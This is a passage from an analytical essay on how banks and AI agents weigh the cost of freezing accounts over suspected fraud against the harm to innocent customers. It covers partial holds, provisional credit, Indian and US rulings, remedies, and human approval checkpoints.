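cost(*a*) = *p*(1 − *e*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*H*ₐ

where *e* is the share of the loss that the action prevents and *H*ₐ is what the action costs an innocent customer. Suppose a hold on the suspicious payment would prevent 80% of the loss, because a thief might still get some money out another way, and would cost an innocent customer $30. With a 30% chance of fraud:

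| Action | Expected loss from fraud | Expected harm to an innocent customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $150 | $0 | $150 |
| Freeze the account | $0 | $388.50 | About $389 |
| Hold the payment | $30 | $21 | $51 |

The hold is best here. With these numbers, it beats doing nothing when the chance of fraud is above 7%, and a freeze beats the hold only above 84%. An agent that used only the 53% threshold would freeze many accounts where a hold would have been better. The CFPB (2022) made a similar criticism of Wells Fargo, which froze accounts "when lesser restraints were available".

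### Estimating the inputs

A bank can use its own records to measure how long its freezes last, but the average can be misleading. Suppose it lifts 90% of mistaken freezes after 3 days and the other 10% after 60. The median is 3 days and the mean is 8.7, but one in ten of the affected customers will miss two monthly rent payments.

Accounts that are still frozen are easy to leave out of the average. If the bank looked at all the accounts after 30 days and averaged only the finished cases, it would get 3 days. Medical researchers count patients who are still alive when a trial ends as having survived at least that long, and a bank can treat open freezes the same way.

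Some freezes last far longer than 60 days. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank froze funds out of misplaced obligation to sender* describes a New Zealander, Leonardo, whose bank kept money frozen while the police investigated. A year and a half later the police said they would take no action, but the bank still refused to release the money because the sender was disputing the payment.

Poor communication probably makes the long freezes more common. Grant (2024) reports in *Accounts Often Frozen for Weeks on Fraud False Positives, Says CFPB* that some US banks didn't notify customers of a freeze, and others did but didn't explain how to restore their accounts. *How long will my account be frozen?* (2026), a help page from the US financial company Novo, gives no estimate beyond "times vary depending on the situation". Customers who don't know whether to expect two days or two months can't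 sensibly decide whether to borrow money for rent.

The automated planning paper *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) separates actions that an agent can reverse within a fixed budget from those it can reverse only by trying until it succeeds, at a cost with no upper limit. A freeze that ends only when the customer gets through on the phone is the second kind, so an operator should be reluctant to call it reversible. At the 1% success rate for calls to California's employment department, about one caller in 20 would need more than 300 attempts.

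The next input is the chance that a bill comes due during the freeze. For one monthly bill and a 14-day freeze that starts on a random day, the chance is about 14/30, or 47%. With three bills on unrelated dates, the chance of hitting at least one is about 85%. An agent that can see a customer's past payments can look up her due dates instead of using these averages. The random-day assumption may understate the risk, because filters react to unusual incoming transfers and people often move money into an account just before a large bill, as the tenant's brother did.

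The bank also has to estimate how much money the customer has elsewhere. Past transfers may show that she has another account, but not how much is in it. The bank could survey a sample of customers, or its agent could ask her whether she has another way to pay. A thief might lie, so the answer should affect the estimate of *H* but not of *p*.

These inputs can be combined to estimate a rare loss. Suppose 10% of mistaken freezes last long enough for a second rent payment to fail, half of those customers have no other money, and 40% of that half lose their homes. Then

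0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.02,

which is the 2% in the example. Simply multiplying the average rates is risky, however. If people with no savings also tend to wait longest, perhaps because they can't afford a lawyer or hours on the phone, the share with no other money will be higher among the long freezes. If it were 80% instead of 50%, the chance of losing a home would rise to 3.2%.

For records, the bank should find out how many firms have received an entry and how quickly others will see it. A shared database can count the searches for each customer. At TransUnion's average rate of sending terrorist-list alerts, less than 2% would have gone out in the first two weeks, so correcting a record quickly can prevent most of the spread. A fraud marker may spread much faster, because banks check for markers whenever someone applies for an account. The bank should also estimate the harm separately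 for each recipient, because a mobile-phone company that refuses a contract does less damage than a bank that closes an account holding someone's wages.

### Following up the customers

Estimates like these need checking against what happened to people. A bank could follow customers whose accounts it wrongly froze and compare them with similar customers whose accounts it didn't freeze.

| Time after the freeze | What to look for |
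|---|---|
| 30 days | Late fees, failed payments and emergency loans |
| 90 days | New late payments on credit files, fraud markers still in place, eviction notices, accounts closed by other banks |
| 365 days | Forced moves, refused credit, lost jobs, and whether the customer still uses the bank |

Some customers would have fallen behind even without the freeze, so the estimate has to compare frozen customers with those who weren't frozen. If 9% of the frozen customers had a new late payment on their credit files after 90 days, against 6% of the others, the freeze probably accounts for 3 percentage points. Attributing all 9% to the freeze would triple the estimate.

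Customers whose fraud scores fell just short of the level that triggers a freeze make a good comparison group, because they should be much like those just above it. A system failure can provide another group, as when Bank of America's filter flagged accounts for two months without freezing them. A bank could compare customers flagged during such a failure with customers flagged just before it.

The bank also has to know which frozen customers were innocent. Once it refuses a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent. Zeimarani and colleagues avoid this problem by using a simulator that records whether each payment is fraudulent. A real bank could thoroughly investigate a random sample of frozen accounts, including those whose owners never called. It could also let a random sample of small flagged payments through and refund any victims. Otherwise it will study only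 the customers who cleared their names, who were probably better organised or had more help than the rest.

Measuring rare losses requires large samples. If a freeze causes a $20,000 loss in 2% of cases, a study of 100 customers has a 13% chance of finding none. A study of 1,000 would find about 20 on average, enough to distinguish a 2% rate from 5% but not reliably from 1.5%. Small banks would need to pool their results. People who have moved or changed banks are also the hardest to reach, and they are likely to include many of those who suffered most, so a study that loses touch with them will underestimate the harm.

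Existing data can't replace a study like this, because complaints over-represent the worst-hit customers and redress payments leave out unproven losses. The banks' internal records may also be unreliable. Many UK firms found discrepancies in their data on why they had refused or closed accounts, according to Mondaq's *FCA update report on payment accounts and closures*.

### When waiting helps

A bank that is unsure about a payment may prefer to freeze it first and investigate later. Arrow and Fisher (1974) give an economic argument for this kind of caution in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers whether to develop an area of wilderness. Development can be postponed but not undone, so if people may learn in the meantime how valuable the wilderness is, preserving it has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs leaves out. The OECD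 defines this *quasi-option value* as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

To the bank, a freeze looks like the reversible choice, because it can release a held payment tomorrow but usually can't recall one it has sent. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a Brazilian case in which the first accounts to receive stolen money passed it on within two to four minutes, and R$863,000 from five victims moved through four layers of accounts in under five hours.

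But a freeze can destroy the customer's options, such as the tenant's chance to pay her rent on time. The OECD acknowledges that both sides of a decision can have irreversible effects, and a freeze is a clear example.

Suppose the bank can find out with certainty within a day whether there is fraud. With a 30% chance of fraud and $500 at stake, doing nothing has an expected cost of $150. If a one-day freeze costs an innocent customer *w*, freezing the account during the investigation has an expected cost of 0.7*w*. The freeze is better as long as *w* is below about $214. On most days it might cost her $10, and freezing would save the bank and its customers $143 on average. If her rent goes out that night, and missing it would cost her $300 in fees and damage to her tenancy, the freeze has an expected cost of $210. That is worse than doing nothing, even though the bank will know by the next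 day whether there is fraud.

Waiting also has no value unless the bank learns something. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided about the land. With a frozen account, the bank mostly has to look for information. If the case sits in a queue for two weeks, the customer goes without the account and the bank learns nothing during that time. The freeze may even hide evidence, because the bank can no longer see how the customer would have used the account.

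An agent should therefore ask what it could find out before the next due date and what that would take. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that operate computers and robots, recommends weighing the resources another observation would use, the chance that it will settle the question, the reversibility of the action and the consequences of a mistake. Calling the tenant's brother might settle the question in five minutes, while running the same filter on the same transfer again would provide no new information.

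### What fraud victims lose

Fraud can do lasting harm too, so a bank that counts evictions only when an account freeze causes them will let too much fraud through. A customer can miss her rent because a thief emptied her account, just as she can because the bank froze it, even if the bank refunds the stolen money three weeks later.

The size of the harm depends on the kind of fraud. Many victims of card fraud lose nothing out of pocket, because their bank covers the loss. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) reports that new-account fraud, in which a criminal opens an account in someone else's name, is less common but can lead to very large losses. Stopping one fraudulent payment may also prevent more fraud and help the police catch the criminal, so Elkan's card example credits the bank with $20 for refusing one.

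So *L* has to include the same kinds of loss as *H*. Suppose the $500 theft would also cause the victim $150 of hardship and a 2% chance of a $20,000 loss. Then *L* is $1,050, and the threshold for a freeze falls from 53% to 35%. At a 40% chance of fraud, freezing becomes better than doing nothing, though the hold is still better than either.

That calculation assumes that the owner of the frozen account is the criminal, as when somebody opens an account to receive stolen money. If a thief has broken into an honest customer's account, the freeze harms her whether or not the bank is right about the fraud. The bank should then freeze only if

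*pL* > *H*,

which, with the same numbers, brings the threshold back up to 53%. But it depends heavily on how much the thief could take. If a freeze would prevent a theft as large as the $8,760 taken from Candace Koole, along with the same hardship and risk, a 6% chance of fraud would justify it.

Exaggerating *H* can be as costly as ignoring it. Suppose a cautious operator puts the cost of every mistaken freeze at $5,000, when the true figure is $555. If leaving a criminal's account unfrozen costs $1,050 (*L*), the operator's agent would not freeze an account with an 80% chance of fraud. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $840, compared with $111 for a freeze.

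Bourla's results show the same trade-off on real card payments. With a limit on the share of legitimate payments it could flag, his model caught 1,141 of 4,064 frauds and wrongly flagged 190 payments. When he chose the threshold to suit the 13-to-1 weighting, it wrongly flagged only 11 payments but caught just 230 frauds. The change avoided 179 wrong flags but let through 911 more frauds, which was worthwhile if a wrong decline really costs 13 times as much as a missed fraud, but not if it costs only twice as much.

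A better detector reduces both kinds of harm. In simulations by Zeimarani and colleagues with a good detector, doing nothing lost 78.5% of the money that criminals tried to steal, while a rule that blocked the most suspicious payments and sent others to analysts lost 12.1%. The rule still did better than doing nothing when they multiplied the assumed harm of a false block by ten. With the weakest detector they tried, the same rule blocked about 423,000 legitimate payments and its total cost was 7.8 times the value of the fraud at stake, so doing nothing was the best policy. Real banks' detectors may do worse than the good one, since simulated criminals can be easier to spot. The simulations also blocked single payments rather than whole accounts.

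Banks are more likely to understate *H* than *L*. When a bank refunds a stolen payment, the loss appears in its accounts that month, but an eviction caused by a freeze never appears there. The best correction is to measure both the same way, by including fraud victims in the follow-up at 30, 90 and 365 days.

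## Narrower actions and more complete remedies

A bank can reduce the harm that outlasts a mistaken restriction by restricting less of a customer's money and by repairing more of the damage afterward. Restricting less leaves more money exposed to theft, but it is usually better because a customer who can still pay rent on time incurs no late fee that someone must later trace and refund.

### Six restraints

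The table lists six restraints, roughly from the least damaging to the most.

| Restraint | Fraud it still lets through | Residual harm it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Fraud by the account's real owner, and scams that trick her into paying | Almost all of it, if she can pass the check within minutes |
| Hold on one payment | Any other payment a thief makes from the account | Her other bills still go out |
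| Hold on the disputed sum | Theft of the rest of the balance, and stolen money that nobody has reported yet | Bills that the rest of the balance covers still go out |
| Block the customer can lift | Fraud by an owner who passes the check | She doesn't have to wait for an employee to review her case |
| Full freeze | Fraud through accounts at other banks | She keeps the account and its payment instructions |
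| Closure | Fraud through accounts at other banks | None |

Holding only her brother's $400 would have let the tenant pay her rent on time. But if her balance had been $1,700, the same hold would have left $1,300, and the rent payment would have failed. Partial holds therefore help customers with little spare money the least. A bank could help them by still allowing payments to established payees, such as a landlord the customer has paid every month for a year. A thief would gain nothing from this exception, but a customer who is laundering money could still use it to pay her own rent.

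The order in the table depends on the details. Holding the rent payment would hurt the tenant more than holding the $400, and a block she can lift in five minutes does less harm than a month-long hold on a disputed sum.

A block is better than a freeze only if passing the check lifts the block. In *M/S S.S. Enterprises vs Uco Bank & Ors*, Justice Singh (2026) describes an Indian company that received 37.12 million rupees on 8 July under a business agreement. UCO Bank did not carry out a transfer the company had ordered, saying that some identity formalities were outstanding. The company completed a biometric check on 10 July, but the transfer still didn't go through. On 13 July its business partner cancelled the deal and demanded a refund. The bank told the company about the freeze a day later, when unfreezing the account would not bring back the deal.

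The CFPB barred Bank of America from freezing an unemployment-benefit card solely because of an automated filter. The bank also had to make restrictions easier to lift by letting Californians try to verify their identity at its branches, where they previously couldn't even report a theft. The order against Wells Fargo similarly required narrower holds when those would be enough.

Customers could also set some restrictions themselves. Draft rules from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, would let them limit their digital payments and add an approval step for large transfers, according to Business Standard's *'Stop switch', payment limits* (2026). The tenant knows when her rent is due, so she could set a limit that allows that payment, though a thief could still take anything below the limit.

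### Provisional credit

US law partly settles who should go without the money while a bank investigates. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers by consumers, gives a bank 10 business days to investigate a reported error, such as an unauthorised withdrawal. The bank can take up to 45 calendar days if it credits the customer with the disputed sum within those 10 days. It can take back this provisional credit if it finds no error.

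The CFPB's order lists three situations in which the longer, 90-day limit applies: debit-card purchases at a shop, transfers that began outside the United States, and transfers within 30 days of the first deposit to the account. The 90-day limit doesn't apply to cash machine withdrawals.

Suppose a thief takes $1,500 and the investigation lasts 45 days. Without a provisional credit, the customer is without the $1,500 the whole time and will miss at least one rent payment if she has no other money. If the bank credits her on the last permitted day, she is without it for about two weeks. The bank covers the other 31 days, which costs it about $13 at 10% interest. A late fee alone could cost her $75, so it makes sense for the bank to bear the cost of the delay.

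False claims can cost the bank far more than the interest. A customer can report a payment that he made himself, spend the credit and abandon the account. If 5% of claimants did this with $1,500 each, the average cost would be $75 per claim, nearly six times the interest. A bank can avoid some of these losses by finishing its investigation before the credit is due, but a fast answer can be wrong, as Bank of America's filter shows. In some cases the bank neither met the 10-day deadline nor provided the credit on time.

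Taking back a credit can also leave a customer short of money, as happened to Kuang Ting Chong at Bank of America. Regulation E requires the bank to tell the customer and, for five business days afterwards, to honour their checks and regular payments without overdraft charges.

Provisional credit replaces missing money, so it doesn't help a customer whose money is still in a frozen account. A similar rule for freezes could require the bank to release a fixed weekly sum for living costs if it missed a review deadline. That would have spared the tenant $45 in loan charges. But this is only a proposal, and it would sometimes let a criminal spend stolen money.

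### India's move to partial freezes

India has gone further than most countries in replacing full account freezes with partial ones. Previously, a dispute over as little as 10 rupees routinely led to a freeze on an account holding hundreds of thousands, according to LiveLaw's *Problem With CFCFRMS*, an article on the government's cyber-fraud reporting system. In January 2026 the Home Ministry approved a procedure that limits a hold to the disputed sum and treats a full freeze as the exception. A customer can complain to a senior district police officer, and the complaint escalates automatically if nobody responds within 15 days.

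Singh (2026), a journalist at Business Standard, reported that banks must lift restrictions on disputed sums below 50,000 rupees within 90 days if no court order exists. Victims can also get refunds of such sums without a court order. Ninety days is still a long time to hold the money, since 50,000 rupees is more than a month's pay for many Indian workers.

A partial hold can also be large. Kushwaha (2026), in *Problem With CFCFRMS*, describes an architecture firm in Kochi that asked for help after its bank put a hold of over 1.35 million rupees on two of its accounts. Limiting the hold to the disputed sum protects a firm like this only if it can pay its staff from what is left.

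Several courts have backed partial holds. LiveLaw reports that the Allahabad High Court told banks to follow the ministry's complaints procedure and said a hold should not exceed the disputed sum unless there is evidence against the rest of the money. The Rajasthan High Court said customers should ordinarily be able to use their remaining balance, according to Thyagarajan's *Rajasthan High Court lays down rules to prevent indiscriminate freezing*.

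The Kerala High Court (2026) likewise tells banks to limit holds to the amount the police specify, but only if the bank doesn't suspect the account of cybercrime or money-mule activity. The rule may therefore not protect a customer whom the bank's filter has wrongly flagged.

Banks still freeze whole accounts over small disputes. *Cannot Freeze Entire Account Over ₹2K Disputed Transaction* (Das, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Calcutta High Court ordered Axis Bank to unfreeze a businessman's account, which had been frozen over a disputed sum of about 2,000 rupees. Later that month, in *Tejhati Fl On Shop vs The Central Bank Of India & Ors* (2026), the same court heard from a shop that couldn't use about 5 million rupees because of a transaction of about 89,000 rupees, less than 2% of the balance. The shop said its whole business had stalled. The court told the police, whose message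 had prompted the freeze, to explain why it covered the entire account.

The Delhi High Court ruled in October that a bank can't freeze an entire account over a small suspicious transaction without "applying mind", which in Indian law means considering the particular case (Thapliyal, 2026). An AI agent that freezes every account above a certain score would probably fail this test. It is less clear whether an agent that weighed the evidence and recorded its reasons would pass.

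In August the Supreme Court had ordered the RBI to write a standard procedure for temporary holds. The RBI published a draft in September and final rules on 27 November. The table compares the two. Its details of the draft come from the Free Press Journal and EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026), and its details of the final rules for payments banks come from Webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026).

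| | September draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's time to explain | 20 days | 7 days |
| Bank's time to decide after that | 10 days | 7 days |
| Release if the authorities give no order | After 60 days of the hold at most | On the 31st day after the bank reports the case, if its own further checks are satisfactory |
| Holds on whole accounts | Only as a last resort | Allowed with senior approval, but banks must avoid "mechanical" use |
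| In force | 1 April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

The final rules allow a hold of about 45 days if every stage takes the full time. A hold of that length on a whole account will include at least one monthly rent date, and about half the time it will include two. The final rules are faster than the draft, but they let a bank keep the hold beyond the 31st day if it isn't satisfied with the account. Their wording on whole-account holds is also weaker than the draft's.

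The shorter deadline for explanations helps customers who reply at once, because the bank must then decide within a week. But a customer who is ill or travelling could easily miss the seven-day deadline, and the bank would then report her to the police, so prompt notice matters more. Banks must notify customers promptly by phone or email, or by the end of the next working day if they have to use another method, according to Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026).

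The RBI can set the same deadlines for every bank, but not every bank has the staff to meet them fairly. Gupta (2026), in *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It*, notes that small co-operative banks can't run a fraud desk around the clock as large banks can, and warns that compliance could become a formality. She also reports that Indians lost about 225 billion rupees to cybercrime in 2025 and that a national registry listed 3.29 million mule accounts by June 2026. In Singapore, by contrast, the police order the restrictions under a law that protects people from being deceived into paying scammers. This adds an outside check, but the Indian cases show that police involvement alone doesn't keep restrictions narrow.

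### Notice and tipping off

Even closing an account can do less harm than freezing it for two weeks, if the customer gets enough warning. Under newer contracts, UK banks must normally give 90 days' notice and explain the closure, unless the explanation would be unlawful. The tenant could use those 90 days to open another account, move her rent payment and tell her employer where to send her wages.

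A bank that suspects crime can close an account without the usual notice. When the evidence is weak, it could instead give normal notice and limit the size of the customer's payments during that period. This would let some fraud through, but the customer would have time to move to another bank.

Laws against tipping off, like the British one that applied to HSBC, limit what a bank can tell a customer. US banks likewise may not tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report. These laws protect reports and investigations, but they don't generally stop a bank from telling a customer that her account is restricted, which documents would help and when the bank will next review the case.

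The Indian rules require the bank to give its reasons for a hold. This might alert a criminal, but the failed payment would alert him anyway. Describing the exact pattern that triggered the filter is riskier, because other criminals could learn to avoid it. A bank can ask the tenant to explain a $400 transfer without revealing why its software flagged the transfer.

Vague wording can itself cause harm. HSBC's brief reference to its legal duties made it easy to guess that the bank suspected Jayesh Shah of a crime. If the bank had said neutrally that it had delayed the payment and that the account held enough money, his former employee would have had less to repeat to the police. A bank's lawyers could approve such wording in advance, so that staff or an AI agent could use it on the first day.

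### A complete reversal

When the tenant's bank finds its mistake, unfreezing her account is the first of seven steps. Organisations have tried some of the others separately, but no one seems to have published a test of the whole sequence.

| Step | For the tenant | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restore access | Unfreeze the account, unless someone has since found a separate reason to restrict it | Routine; Thailand set a target of four hours |
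| 2. Rerun failed payments | Send the $1,500 rent if it is still unpaid | A proposal |
| 3. Refund fees charged by others | Pay her $120 | The UK ombudsman orders refunds case by case |
| 4. Withdraw records | Ask every recipient to delete or correct its entry | The law requires some of this, with mixed results |
| 5. Provide a letter for creditors | Confirm that the bank caused the late rent | The US Social Security Administration does this for people it has wrongly recorded as dead |
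| 6. Pay for the remaining loss | Compensate her for the worry and any loss she can show | Bank of America and Wells Fargo, under CFPB orders |
| 7. Check again later | Ask what has happened after 30, 90 and 365 days | A proposal |

Rerunning payments automatically could create a new error. If the tenant has already paid her landlord with borrowed money, a second $1,500 payment could leave her unable to pay her next bill. So the bank should show her a list of the failed payments and let her choose which to send. If she can't afford them all, the rent should probably go first, because an eviction would harm her more than losing her phone service.

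The bank could refund small fees without asking for receipts. Checking a $75 charge might take an employee an hour, and the customer would have to find the paperwork. Some customers would exaggerate, so the bank could cap these payments at, say, $200 and ask for evidence above that.

To withdraw records, the bank can tell a fraud database to delete a marker and ask it which firms have seen the marker. For accurate records, such as the landlord's report of late rent, a letter from the bank would help most if it gave the dates of the freeze, confirmed that the account held enough to pay the rent during that time, and named someone at the bank who could verify this. The letter needn't mention fraud, since that would only worry the landlord.

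The bank also has to find the people it owes. The CFPB required Bank of America to identify affected customers who no longer had active cards, and to look for a current address before sending any money. If a payment was returned or a check went uncashed, the bank had to keep trying for 360 days. This matters most for customers who lost their homes, because they no longer live at their old address.

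The later checks can reveal harm that nobody could have compensated on the day of the release. If the landlord refuses to renew the tenant's lease in the spring, the 365-day check would reveal this, and the bank could still write to the next landlord or help with moving costs.

### What an agent should do before it acts

Most of these steps are easier if the agent prepares for them before it freezes anything. It could start by listing who else the freeze would affect. The tenant's payment history would show rent due on the first, payments to a car lender and a phone company, and wages from her employer. If the agent saved this list with the due dates, an employee could later see which payments had failed. The RBI will require banks to keep certain records of each hold for five years: its dates, the reasons for it, and the bank's correspondence with the customer and the police. A bank could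 comply without recording any missed bills.

The agent shouldn't contact the people on the list without the customer's consent, because telling her landlord about a fraud flag would do more damage than a late payment would. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected outsider may need to know only which action involved them, who claimed the authority for it, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. The tenant's letter could give her landlord most of this information.

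Every restriction should also have an expiry time. If the agent froze the tenant's account at noon on the thirtieth, it could set the freeze to end that evening, before her rent was due to go out, unless an employee renewed it and wrote down why. A forgotten case would then end in the customer's favour, as on Pix.

A criminal who knew when a freeze would expire could wait until then, so the bank might keep the expiry time secret. Employees might also renew every freeze out of habit. In some cases the law doesn't allow the bank to release the money, as when a British bank is waiting for permission to make a payment. In those cases, the expiry should trigger a review by a senior employee.

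To prepare the remedy, the agent confirms before the freeze that it or someone on duty can lift it, and has the notice, the letter and a budget for refunds ready. If the agent can't work out how it would repair an action, it should treat the action as irreversible. For instance, it may be able to freeze and unfreeze an account but not to recall a fraud marker once other banks have seen it. It could then freeze the account now and leave the marker to a person.

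Human approval is worth its cost when the expected residual harm is high. If *p* is the probability of fraud, *R* the average residual loss to an innocent customer, *k* the share of mistakes that a reviewer would catch and *c* the cost of a review, then the agent should ask when

*k*(1 − *p*)*R* > *c*.

With a 30% chance of fraud and a 2% chance of a $20,000 loss, the expected harm from mistakes, (1 − *p*)*R*, is $280. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes prevents $140 of that expected harm, far more than the $10 of staff time the review takes.

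Waiting for approval also gives a thief time to move the money, so *c* should include that risk. Shi and DiFranzo want checkpoints before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, or that affect people other than the one who gave the instruction, because approval afterwards comes too late. For a suspicious transfer, the agent could hold the $400 for two hours while it asks an employee whether to take any broader action. If the employee said no, the tenant would lose very little.

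The evidence for these requirements is thin. Researchers have replayed recorded agent runs through an approval gate and tested undo functions on files, but neither experiment measured harm to a bank's customers. Shi and DiFranzo based their recommendations on 63 public documents, only 6 of which clearly showed where an agent would stop for a check. Expiry times, lists of affected people and remedies prepared in advance are sensible proposals that a bank could test by introducing them at some branches before others.

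An agent should apply the approval rule to each batch of planned actions as well as to each individual action. A freeze with $2 of expected residual harm may not justify a $10 review. But if the agent is about to freeze 10,000 accounts because they match the same new pattern, the expected harm is $20,000, and a person should review a sample first.
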